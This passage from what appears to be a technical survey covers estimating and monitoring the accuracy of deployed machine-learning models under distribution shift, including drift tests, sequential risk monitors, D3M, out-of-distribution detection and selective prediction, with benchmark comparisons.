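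live error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(network, critic) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and live examples. With 10,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points. With only 68 live examples, as in the smallest of their tests, it adds at least 18.

Without that term, the limit holds in both earlier examples. In the cough clinic, the worst critic disagrees with the network on every patient with a cough, which is 62.5% of live patients and 50% of source patients. The limit is 20% + 12.5% = 32.5%, above both possible error rates. For the ink network, the worst critic labels every unmarked lesion cancerous. It disagrees with the network on all the live lesions but only on the unmarked half of the validation lesions, so the limit is 10% + 50% = 60%. The true error is 50%, while the estimate from average confidence was 10%.

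The limit fails if the correct answers change but the inputs don't. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis but treats the same kinds of patient as before, every critic disagrees with the network equally often on old and new data. The discrepancy is then zero, and the limit stays at the old error rate no matter how many of the network's answers are wrong under the new definition.

The critic also can't be too simple. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics whose input is either the network's internal features or only its class scores. On 11 image benchmarks, the limit based on class scores held in 99% of cases and was 15 points from the true error on average. The limit based on features always held but was 28 points away. ATC was closer, at 6.7 points, but overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points.

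Those figures exclude networks trained with *domain-adversarial training*, which trains a network to represent source and live inputs similarly. This makes it hard for a critic to tell the two sets apart, so the discrepancy comes out too small. For these networks, the limit based on class scores held in only 75% of cases.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how the critic learns. Training can't maximise disagreement directly, so it minimises a smoother loss instead. With more than two classes, minimising that loss can lead the critic to agree where disagreeing would raise the discrepancy. Their condition implies that, with ten classes, this happens for inputs between 1 and 1.8 times as common in deployment as in the source data. The critic then falls short of the largest possible discrepancy, so the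 limit may be too low.

The corrected loss gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. But with either loss, the limit failed more often than stated when δ was small. An operator who asks for 99% certainty may therefore get less, even on the benchmarks used to develop the method.

### How large the errors are

Most comparisons of these estimators come from people proposing a new one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested them on 18 groups of shifted images, with networks saved at different stages of training. Their own method, FRAP, mixes the network's outputs with those of CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and treats the mixture as a stand-in for the labels. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*,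 used 197 shifts in three image tasks, including skin lesions photographed at seven other institutions. The table gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points:

| | 18 groups, average | 18 groups, worst group | 197 shifts, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 22.1 | 7.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
| Agreement between two networks | 14.9 | 31.3 | not tested |
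| ATC | 8.5 | 19.6 | 4.4 |
| COTT (based on matching distributions) | 6.7 | 13.8 | not tested |
| FRAP | 6.5 | 12.4 | not tested |

The "worst group" figures are averages, so some individual estimates were further off. FRAP has only a tiny lead over COTT and was the best method on only six of the 18 groups. Most of its advantage over ATC comes from CLIP. When the researchers replaced CLIP's outputs with random ones, FRAP's average error rose to 8.1 points, close to ATC's 8.5.

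An estimator's rank can change from one test to another, even on the same dataset. On shifted handwritten digits, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence was off by 14.8 points and ATC by about 3 points. In the 2026 test with 18 groups, average confidence was off by only 2.0 points on digits, while ATC was off by 10 to 14 points. The two tests used different kinds of network, and the later one included networks from various stages of training. An operator can't assume that the best estimator in a published comparison will be best for their own network.

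In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC estimated accuracy poorly when the live images showed kinds of object absent from training, such as new breeds within a familiar class of animal. Its estimates were off by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the score used. Estimates based on average confidence were off by 22 to 30 points.

The estimators also do poorly under label shift. In the test with 197 shifts, some of the networks had trained on data in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Such networks tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident with rare ones. Correcting for this separately for each predicted class reduced the average error of a temperature-scaled version of ATC from 4.5 points to 2.9. But when the researchers kept only the two rarest classes in the test data, the estimators were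 off by 27 points on average, and by 21.7 with the separate corrections.

These comparisons use image classifiers. Garg and colleagues also tested two text tasks with DistilBERT, a small language model adapted to classification. ATC's accuracy estimate was off by 1.6 points when predicting star ratings from product reviews and by 7.1 when detecting toxic comments. Estimates based on agreement between two models were off by about 17 points or more on both tasks.

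For language models that write their answers, recent papers have tested measures of confidence in individual answers more than estimates of overall accuracy. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compares the average log-probability of the tokens in a model's answer with predictors trained to recognise which questions the model will get right. The trained predictors learned which kinds of question were easy and did much worse when the mix of questions changed. The log-probabilities needed no training and were less affected by such changes.

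*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a model's confidence on mathematics problems in some languages and tests it in others. The expected calibration error was 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.08 for the paper's own method, which is based on agreement between answers. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed this error, and can be smaller because overconfidence and underconfidence offset each other. Using average confidence to estimate accuracy would therefore have been off by at most 14 and 8 percentage points on average, respectively. However, calculating those limits required labels from the new languages, and the paper acknowledges that the change of language voids its method's formal guarantee.

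Another difficulty is that a language model's confidence may not depend on what its answer means. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested ten confidence measures on 11 language models. Most were stable when the wording changed, but they often stayed the same when the meaning of the answer changed. The average of such confidence scores could therefore stay the same while more answers became wrong.

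### What a few labels add

Labels from deployment provide information about P(Y|X) there, which the unlabelled data lack. In the cough clinic, 30% of patients without a cough are infected under covariate shift, compared with 53.3% under label shift. If one of these two explanations is true, testing 100 patients without a cough for the infection would identify the right one about 99% of the time.

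A random sample of all patients doesn't need that condition, and it measures the live error directly, whatever kind of shift has occurred. But it needs more labels to answer the same question. Distinguishing an error rate of 17.5% from one of 22.5% with similar reliability takes about 1,500 labels.

Much smaller random samples of labelled cases can roughly match the estimators' accuracy. If a network's live accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 50 random labelled cases will be off by about 4.5 points on average, close to ATC's average error of 4.4 points in the more favourable of the two 2026 tests. About 15 labels would match ATC's 8.5-point error in the other test. A labelled sample also gives a margin of error for the network being checked, which at 80% accuracy is about 5.5 points either way with 200 labels, at 95% confidence. ATC's average error on other people's benchmarks can't be used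 as a margin of error for a new shift.

The estimators can still be useful where labels are slow or expensive to obtain, or where an operator has to monitor hundreds of sites. Labelling a sample from a few sites shows how far off an estimator is at those sites. If it overestimates accuracy by ten percentage points at one hospital, the operator has good reason to distrust it at similar hospitals. But accurate estimates at the sampled sites don't guarantee that the estimates will be accurate after the data shifts again.

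An operator can also combine labelled and unlabelled data. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) uses a few labels, many unlabelled inputs and the scores of several classifiers for the same task, and gets better estimates than the labels alone give. Its tests cover only labelled and unlabelled data from the same distribution. This is true of live data if the operator labels a random sample of it, but not if the labels come from the old validation set and the inputs have since changed.

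The labelled cases have to be a random sample of the live ones, and cases labelled without deliberate sampling rarely are. A bank's repayment records, for example, cover only the applicants it accepted. Customer complaints are even less representative, because people seldom report correct answers.

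## Which monitors can tell a harmful shift from a harmless one?

An operator who can estimate live accuracy still has to decide when a change is serious enough to act on. A *monitor* is a program that checks live data at intervals and raises an alarm when the data meet a stated condition. Ideally, it would raise an alarm only for a *harmful shift*, a distribution shift that increases the network's risk by more than a stated tolerance, such as two percentage points. But the most common monitors react to any change in the data, because detecting a change requires no labels.

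### The ordinary drift alarm

The operator keeps a reference sample, usually from the validation data, and compares each day's or week's live data with it. A *two-sample test* gives the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as these do. The operator can run the test on the inputs, the network's internal features or its outputs.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples on one numeric variable at a time. For every value, it computes the share of each sample at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30% of the reference patients are 50 or younger, compared with 42% of this week's, the statistic is at least 12 percentage points.

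*Maximum mean discrepancy* compares many numbers at once. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the live sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

The result is close to zero if live inputs resemble reference inputs as much as they resemble each other. To check whether a value is unusually high, the examiner shuffles the two samples together many times and recalculates the value each time.

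A third approach is to train a classifier to tell reference inputs from live ones, using half of each sample. If it does better than chance on the other half, the samples differ.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise to the images, rotated and zoomed them, turned them into adversarial examples or removed images of one class, at several strengths. The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected at the 5% level, by number of live images:

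| | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, network's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the samples apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the class probabilities worked best overall, which is convenient because a classifier already produces them. The idea comes from Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift, but it also worked on other shifts. Detection depended heavily on the number of images and the size of the shift. With 20 images, the test detected 54% of the large shifts and none of the small ones. With 10,000 images, it detected every large shift and 54% of the small ones.

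Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. COIL-100 is a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the reference images showed one side of each object and the live images showed the other, the tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a difference between MNIST's training and test images, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This difference was harmless too, although the p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

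Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check for harm with a few labels. The classifier that separates the samples also ranks the live images by how confidently it identifies them as live. Someone labels the highest-ranked images, and if the network does badly on them, the shift may be harmful. In their tests, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the images. However, the check measures accuracy only on the most unusual inputs. If 2% of inputs have changed and the network gets all of those wrong, the measured accuracy will be very low, although the overall error rate has risen by at most two percentage points.

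### Why drift alarms are so frequent

An operator who tests 200 features every day at the 5% level can expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day, even if nothing changes. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests. Testing each feature at 0.025% keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, which could still mean false alarms on about 18 days a year. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a gap of about 6.1 percentage points at the 5% level but 9.5 at the corrected level.

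Large samples cause a different kind of unwanted alarm, which the correction does little to prevent. With a million inputs in each sample, a gap of 0.2 points is significant at the 5% level, and 0.3 points is enough after the correction. Live data will nearly always differ from the reference sample by that much, if only because of the season or the day of the week. The difference is real, but 0.3 points in one feature is unlikely to affect the network noticeably.

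A large difference can also be harmless if the network hardly uses the feature. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* reports that engineers rely on drift alarms even though these correlate only weakly with lost performance. Raising the alarm threshold would mean fewer alarms but would not separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, because the test uses no information about the network's errors.

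### Monitoring the error rate itself

If some live labels arrive, the operator can monitor risk directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a method for this in 2022, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe and extend. At each time step the operator labels a random sample of live cases. The *running risk* is the average of the network's risks at all the steps so far. The monitor calculates a lower bound on it, L, and an upper bound on the source risk, U, and raises an alarm when

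L > U + tolerance

An upper bound on the source risk needs to hold only once, but the lower bound has to hold at every step, because the operator will act on the first alarm. Checking an ordinary 95% bound again and again gives chance many opportunities to produce one. If someone applies a standard two-sided test at the 5% level to accumulating data in which nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 evenly spaced checks and 37% after 100. It approaches certainty if the checks never stop. The monitor therefore needs

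P(running risk ≥ L at every step) ≥ 1 − δ_T

where δ_T is the permitted probability that the bound ever fails.

A simple way to achieve this is to give each check a share of δ_T. If check k gets δ_T / (k(k + 1)), the shares never add up to more than δ_T, however long the monitoring lasts. With equal numbers of labels at each check and n labels so far, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

L = measured running error − √( ln(k(k + 1)/δ_T) / (2n) )

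Suppose a network gets 8% of 10,000 validation cases wrong. If we allow a 2.5% chance that the upper bound U fails, U is 9.4%. With a tolerance of two points, the monitor raises an alarm when L exceeds 11.4%. The operator labels 500 live cases a week and also sets δ_T at 2.5%, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the network's error rate is 15% from the first week, and the samples match this rate exactly, L is 11.2% after five weeks and 11.5% after six, so the monitor raises the alarm in week six, after 3,000 labels. A bound meant for a single check would have raised it in week three, but would not guarantee the 5% limit on false alarms.

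This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of each period's live cases. Zhang and colleagues use the same alarm rule with a tighter bound that accounts for how much the measured errors vary.

The running average makes the monitor slow if the network has worked well for a long time. If the network in the example had kept its 8% error rate for 20 weeks before it rose to 15%, the running risk would take eight weeks to reach 10%, the level that counts as harmful, and the alarm would come 43 weeks after the change. Other methods test the current risk instead of the running average. An operator can also restart the monitor from time to time, but each restart gives it another chance to raise a false alarm, so the operator has to divide the permitted probability of a false alarm among the restarts.

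### Adding predictions to a few labels

Labels are often too expensive for this. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number needed by having a helper model predict labels for the unlabelled cases. Their method, *prediction-powered risk monitoring*, estimates the risk at each step as

η × predicted error on unlabelled cases + (true error on labelled cases − η × predicted error on labelled cases)

The predicted error is the share of the network's answers that disagree with the helper's predictions. The term in brackets corrects for the helper's mistakes, and η sets how much weight the helper's predictions get. When η = 0, only the labelled cases count.

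In an invented example with η = 1, the helper disagrees with 12% of the network's answers to 1,000 unlabelled questions. On another 100 questions that the operator has labelled, it disagrees with 14 of the network's answers, but 20 are wrong. The helper therefore underestimates the error rate on the labelled questions by six percentage points, so the estimated error rate for all the questions is 12% + 6% = 18%.

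The estimate is correct on average however bad the helper is, because the helper's expected error is the same on labelled and unlabelled cases and so cancels out. A good helper makes the estimate more precise. In the example, if 12 of the 14 answers the helper disagreed with were wrong, the standard error falls from 4.0 points with the labels alone to 3.3. Reaching 3.3 without the helper would take about 150 labels instead of 100.

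The monitor applies the same alarm rule to these estimates, with the same limit on its probability of ever raising a false alarm. The weight η can change over time, but it must depend only on data from earlier steps, or the estimate could become biased. A larger η also widens the range of possible estimates, which runs from −η to 1 + η. With η = 1, this range is three times as wide as for an ordinary error rate. The bound has to allow for the wider range, so a poor helper can delay the alarm.

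Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. In one test, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs and used a much deeper network as the helper. The true running risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. An unsupervised monitor, which uses a proxy for the loss instead of labels, raised no alarm during the test.

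A network can also be its own helper. This would be useless with 0-1 loss, because the network's error against its own answers is always zero, so the team used a squared loss, which also depends on the network's confidence. The alarm then came at about step 760, compared with 790 using labels alone.

For the language-model test, they monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, as it answered benchmark questions on general knowledge, medicine and everyday reasoning. From step 200, they introduced questions that a larger model had got wrong. The running risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without. With η fixed at 1, the alarm came on average at step 528 with the weakest helper, hardly better than with labels alone, and at step 461 with GPT-4.1. Adjusting η over time brought these averages down to 509 and 450. In runs without a harmful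 shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

The improvement is modest. Predictions shortened the delay by about 20% in the first image test and 12% in the language-model test, and the monitor still needed about 220 steps after the limit was passed. Most of the tests allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, and lowering that probability would lengthen the delay. An approximate formula in the paper implies that, with a well-tuned bound, halving the amount by which the risk exceeds the alarm threshold roughly quadruples the delay, so a slight deterioration can go undetected for a long time.

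### Disagreement without labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that tries to detect harm without live labels. D3M measures how much other versions of the network could disagree with the deployed one. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic uses a similar idea, but D3M doesn't train anything on the live data and doesn't need the training data after release.

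- **Train.** The developer gives the network a last layer that produces a probability distribution over class scores, instead of one fixed set of scores. Sampling from this distribution gives slightly different versions of the network.
- **Calibrate.** The developer draws m held-out inputs and samples K sets of predictions for them. For each set, the *disagreement rate* is the share of inputs for which the sampled class differs from the network's usual answer. The monitor records the highest of the K rates, then repeats this many times with new draws of inputs.
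- **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the same maximum for m live inputs. At a 10% significance level, it raises an alarm if the result is at or above the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

For instance, if the 90th percentile is 12 disagreements in 50 inputs, a live maximum of 16 in 50 raises an alarm. The reasoning is that if several versions fit the source data but disagree about the live inputs, the source data aren't enough to determine the right answers for those inputs.

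Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which a shift was known to reduce accuracy. The first contains heart disease records from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is the set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that each method detected with 10 and 50 live inputs:

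| | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron (trains rival networks on live data) | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Test on network's outputs | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell the samples apart | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |

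D3M did much better than the two ordinary drift tests on CIFAR-10.1, where the images look similar but accuracy is lower. But its results on the heart disease data were erratic. Its detection rate was only 25% with 20 inputs, lower than with 10, and with 50 inputs the rate had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs.

D3M's false-alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10% in these tests. To check whether it also ignored harmless shifts, the team used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. They trained the network on records from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Accuracy hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. The paper plots these rates without listing them, and gives the significance level as 10% in the text but 5% in the captions. When the team trained a network on patients aged 18 to 52 and added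 more and more patients of other ages to the test data, accuracy clearly fell, and all the methods detected the change.

Even a 10% false-alarm rate is a problem if harmful shifts are rare. If one window in 50 contains a harmful shift and the monitor detects 74% of them, only about one alarm in eight will be genuine.

D3M's guarantee applies to an idealised version that searches every rival that fits the source data, whereas D3M itself only samples them. The guarantee covers two-class problems and assumes that each input's correct answer stays the same and that some model of the same type could give all the correct answers. Under these assumptions, a fall in accuracy always means that some rival disagrees with the network more on live data than on source data, because the model that gives all the correct answers is such a rival. The monitor can still miss the fall if the network is poorly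 trained, since other rivals may already disagree with it just as much on source data.

More disagreement doesn't always mean lower accuracy. A network may be right about older patients even though its training data contain none and equally good rivals would be wrong about them. If older patients start to appear, disagreement rises while accuracy stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues offer a condition under which more disagreement does imply lower accuracy. Some rival's disagreement with the network must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the most by which the probability of any set of inputs can change and ε is the error allowed on source data. No shift can meet this condition, because the inputs on which the two disagree are themselves a set whose probability can change by at most κ. The theory limits false alarms only for shifts that leave every rival's disagreement no higher than before.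 The evidence that D3M can ignore other harmless shifts comes from the experiments.

D3M also depends on the network's confidence. Versions that differ only in the last layer tend to agree, so Nguyen and colleagues draw each answer at random from a version's class probabilities. A version that is 60% confident in the network's usual answer will then give a different answer 40% of the time. If a network relies on surgical ink and remains just as confident when the ink is missing, D3M may detect nothing.

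### Thresholds, bets and pipeline records

Another label-free monitor comes from *selective prediction*, in which a network gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. If 10% of validation inputs fall below the threshold, a window of 1,000 live inputs from the same distribution should contain about 100, give or take 19. A count of 150 is strong evidence of a shift that lowers the network's confidence. ATC turns the same count into an accuracy estimate, while this monitor only tests whether the count is unusual. Checking several thresholds can reveal changes that a single threshold would miss. Like ATC, this monitor fails when the network is wrong but confident.

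*Conformal martingales* use labels as they arrive. The monitor scores how badly the network's output fits each label and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at fair odds that the ranks will be uneven. If it raises an alarm when its money reaches 20 units, the probability that it ever raises one without a change is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

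An ordinary conformal martingale also reacts to harmless changes, as Zhang and colleagues note of earlier work of this kind. WATCH, a 2025 method, weights the earlier cases by how common their inputs are in deployment, as importance weighting does. Mild covariate shifts then no longer make the ranks uneven, but concept shifts and covariate shifts too severe for the weights to correct still do. If the weights are accurate, this removes one source of unwanted alarms. A remaining alarm shows that the relation between scores and inputs has changed, but it doesn't show that the risk has passed a tolerance.

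*Counterfactual Model Testing* (October 2026) uses records from the software that prepares a model's inputs. In its main example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a fault in joining two tables fills in zeros for active listeners. The inputs can look the same in both cases. If the records show that the fault affected half the rows, the operator can introduce it into half the rows of an older, labelled dataset. The operator then reweights that dataset to match the current subscribers, using only features the fault did not affect, and scores the model on it.

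When some of the subscriber data were missing, this method estimated the model's accuracy to within 3.0 percentage points on average. Importance weighting alone was off by 4.9 points, and assuming that accuracy had not changed was off by 13.5. These results are for simulated faults, under the assumption that the operator had identified all of them. When several faults occurred at once, the estimates got worse as the operator identified fewer of them.

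The same method can estimate how much a repair would help. In week six of a 12-week simulation, the fault in combining tables affected many subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. Repairing an error in payment types would have gained the most. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The fall was in the original data before the researchers added any faults, and its cause is unknown. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on these estimates would not have known about the fall for more than a month.

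### What each monitor needs and misses

No label-free monitor can detect a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, such as a hospital's new definition of sepsis. This follows from the impossibility result for accuracy estimates. The distributions of the network's features, outputs and confidence also stay the same, so a monitor that uses only these and the inputs will raise alarms no more often than before.

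| Monitor | Live labels | Guarantee | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | None | Limits false alarms when nothing has changed | Tens of inputs for large shifts, thousands for small ones | Whether a change is harmful |
| Confidence thresholds | None | Same | One window | Confident mistakes |
| D3M | None | Limits false alarms for an idealised version, under strong assumptions | One window, often 10 to 50 inputs in tests | Confident mistakes |
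| Counterfactual testing | None, but needs older labelled data and pipeline records | None | One batch | Unrecorded faults |
| Sequential risk monitoring | Random sample at each step | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for any shift | Often hundreds or thousands of labels | Recent harm after a long good period |
| Prediction-powered risk monitoring | Smaller random sample at each step | Same | 12% to 20% shorter in two tests | Same |
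| Weighted conformal martingale | Labelled cases as they arrive | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, if the weights are right | Depends on the bets and the size of the change | Whether a change exceeds the tolerance |

Only the two risk monitors directly test whether the risk has risen by more than the tolerance. The table gives their delays in labels, not days, and a bank could need months or years to collect 3,000 repayment labels.

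## Can a network's single wrong answers be flagged as they occur?

A risk monitor can show that a network's error rate has risen from 8% to 15%, but not which answers are wrong. To stop a wrong answer before anyone acts on it, an operator needs a checker that runs on every input and flags doubtful answers. Many checkers detect unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong answers.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

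Suppose a network learned to name animals from daytime photographs, and a checker flags any image unlike the training data. The checker would flag a photograph of a cat at night even if the network recognised the cat correctly. It would miss the error if the network mistook a husky for a wolf in an ordinary daytime photograph.

*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to find unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones a network gets wrong. A network may still correctly classify an unfamiliar image of a class it knows, such as a cat photographed at night. Benchmarks can hide this difference because they often use images of classes that the network has no name for. As *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) notes, a network is always wrong on such images by definition.

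*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common methods are poorly suited even to finding unfamiliar inputs. Some methods treat high uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity, though a familiar input can also be hard to classify. Others measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, though a distant input isn't always from a new class. Larger models and more data did not fix these problems.

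A training method can make a network better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at flagging its own wrong answers. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one of them with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at telling CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits, but its confidence was less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

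### Four signals

A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class c) = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k)

The *maximum softmax probability*, usually called the classifier's confidence, is the largest probability the softmax output gives to any class. A checker can flag an answer if this probability is below a threshold.

The *energy score* uses the same class scores but doesn't turn them into probabilities. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, it is ln(Σ e^(z_k)). Three invented images show the difference:

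| Scores for cat, dog and ship | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 88% | 10.1 |
| 3, 1, −7 | 88% | 3.1 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 50% | 10.7 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it can't separate the top two images. The energy score can, and it rates the image with low scores as less familiar. But it rates the bottom image as the most familiar, even though the network's output makes cat and dog equally likely.

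A checker can also measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples. The *Mahalanobis distance* from a class is

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the input's list of features, μ is the class average and Σ now stands for the table of how the features vary together. A feature that varies widely in training therefore counts for less. The checker takes the smallest distance over all classes. Another version uses the distance to the nearest training examples. Either would miss the husky if its features were typical of wolves.

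*Activation-pattern monitors* record which neurons the training inputs activate. A simple one stores the on-off pattern of a late layer for each correctly classified training image. After deployment, it flags an answer if the new input's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a set number of neurons.

Prophecy, a more elaborate tool, trains a decision tree on neuron values to separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy. It caught only 5% of the errors and flagged 2% of the right answers. The network had made few mistakes on its training images, so the tree had few to learn from. With a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, Prophecy caught 74% of errors but flagged 18% of right answers. These figures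 are approximate, because the error counts behind them don't match the network's error count elsewhere in the paper.

### Refusing to answer

Selective prediction, mentioned earlier as a way to detect shift, can also stop individual errors, because the network gives no answer when it isn't confident enough. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate on those answers. Take an invented network that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong:

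| Confidence threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 850 | 30 | 85% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1% |

At the 80% threshold, a person has to handle 150 cases, 70 of which the network would have got wrong. This works even if the confidences aren't calibrated, as long as they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

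Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the selective risk, but the sample size is the number of answered cases. With 850 answered cases and a threshold fixed in advance, the margin is 4.7 points, so the true risk could be as high as 8.2%. This bound holds only for inputs from the source distribution. In one test by Li, Sha and colleagues, the best softmax threshold was 0.952 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10 and 0.766 when they were handwritten digits.

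### Which signals hold up

Plain softmax confidence has been hard to improve on for detecting a network's errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared many confidence scores on several sources of failure and found that softmax confidence did best overall. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), none of the more advanced scores beat it consistently across datasets. Methods known to improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily improve error detection.

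The 2026 comparison by Li, Sha and colleagues includes DeiT-B, an image network with 82% accuracy on ImageNet. They mixed ImageNet test images with images of unfamiliar classes, and counted an answer to an unfamiliar image as an error. The table gives the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better:

| Signal | Unfamiliar classes similar to ImageNet's | Very different images |
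|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 26.1% | 10.3% |
| Energy score | 35.6% | 21.4% |

None of the 18 alternatives beat softmax confidence on the similar classes, and only one did on the very different images. The energy score did better on a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, roughly matching softmax confidence on similar classes and slightly beating it on very different images. The test with similar classes is harsher than most deployments because more than half of its images were unfamiliar.

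Li, Sha and colleagues recommend two scores with separate thresholds, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for errors. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence reduced the average risk to 22.6% on similar classes and 7.7% on very different images. But they used the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so adding a second score could never make the result worse. An operator who has to choose the thresholds beforehand should expect a smaller gain.

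These comparisons cover image classifiers, and the evidence for the largest language models is much thinner. For written answers, the closest equivalent to softmax confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens, but the tests described earlier used only small models. This average can also be misleadingly low when a model has several ways to word the same answer, because the probability is divided among them. When an interface doesn't provide token probabilities, repeated sampling is the main alternative.

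### Checking the answer against inner layers

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021) introduces SelfChecker, which checks whether a network's inner layers support its final answer. It is based on the observation that an inner layer sometimes indicates the right class even though the final answer is wrong.

- **Record.** For each class and layer, SelfChecker estimates how common different feature values are among the training images. It places a small bell curve on each image's values and adds the curves together.
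- **Select.** It uses validation data to find which combination of layers best reveals errors for each class the network might predict.
- **Check.** For a live image, each selected layer points to the class whose training features are most like the image's. If at least half of the layers point to a class other than the network's answer, SelfChecker prepares an alarm. A further comparison of layers can cancel the alarm or raise one that the vote missed.

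For example, if a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 1 but three of five selected layers indicate 6, SelfChecker would normally flag the answer.

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, extended the tool to suggest better replacement answers. When SelfChecker++ raises an alarm, it generates a similar image that looks more like the training data and runs the network on that. The table shows some of its results, with the last column calculated from the others:

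| Dataset and network | Network's accuracy | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 99.4% | 62.5% | 0.2% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.5% | 61.9% | 2.0% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 92.1% | 52.2% | 0.6% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 69.5% | 81.0% | 7.1% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNet | 44.0% | 92.3% | 48.5% | 71% |

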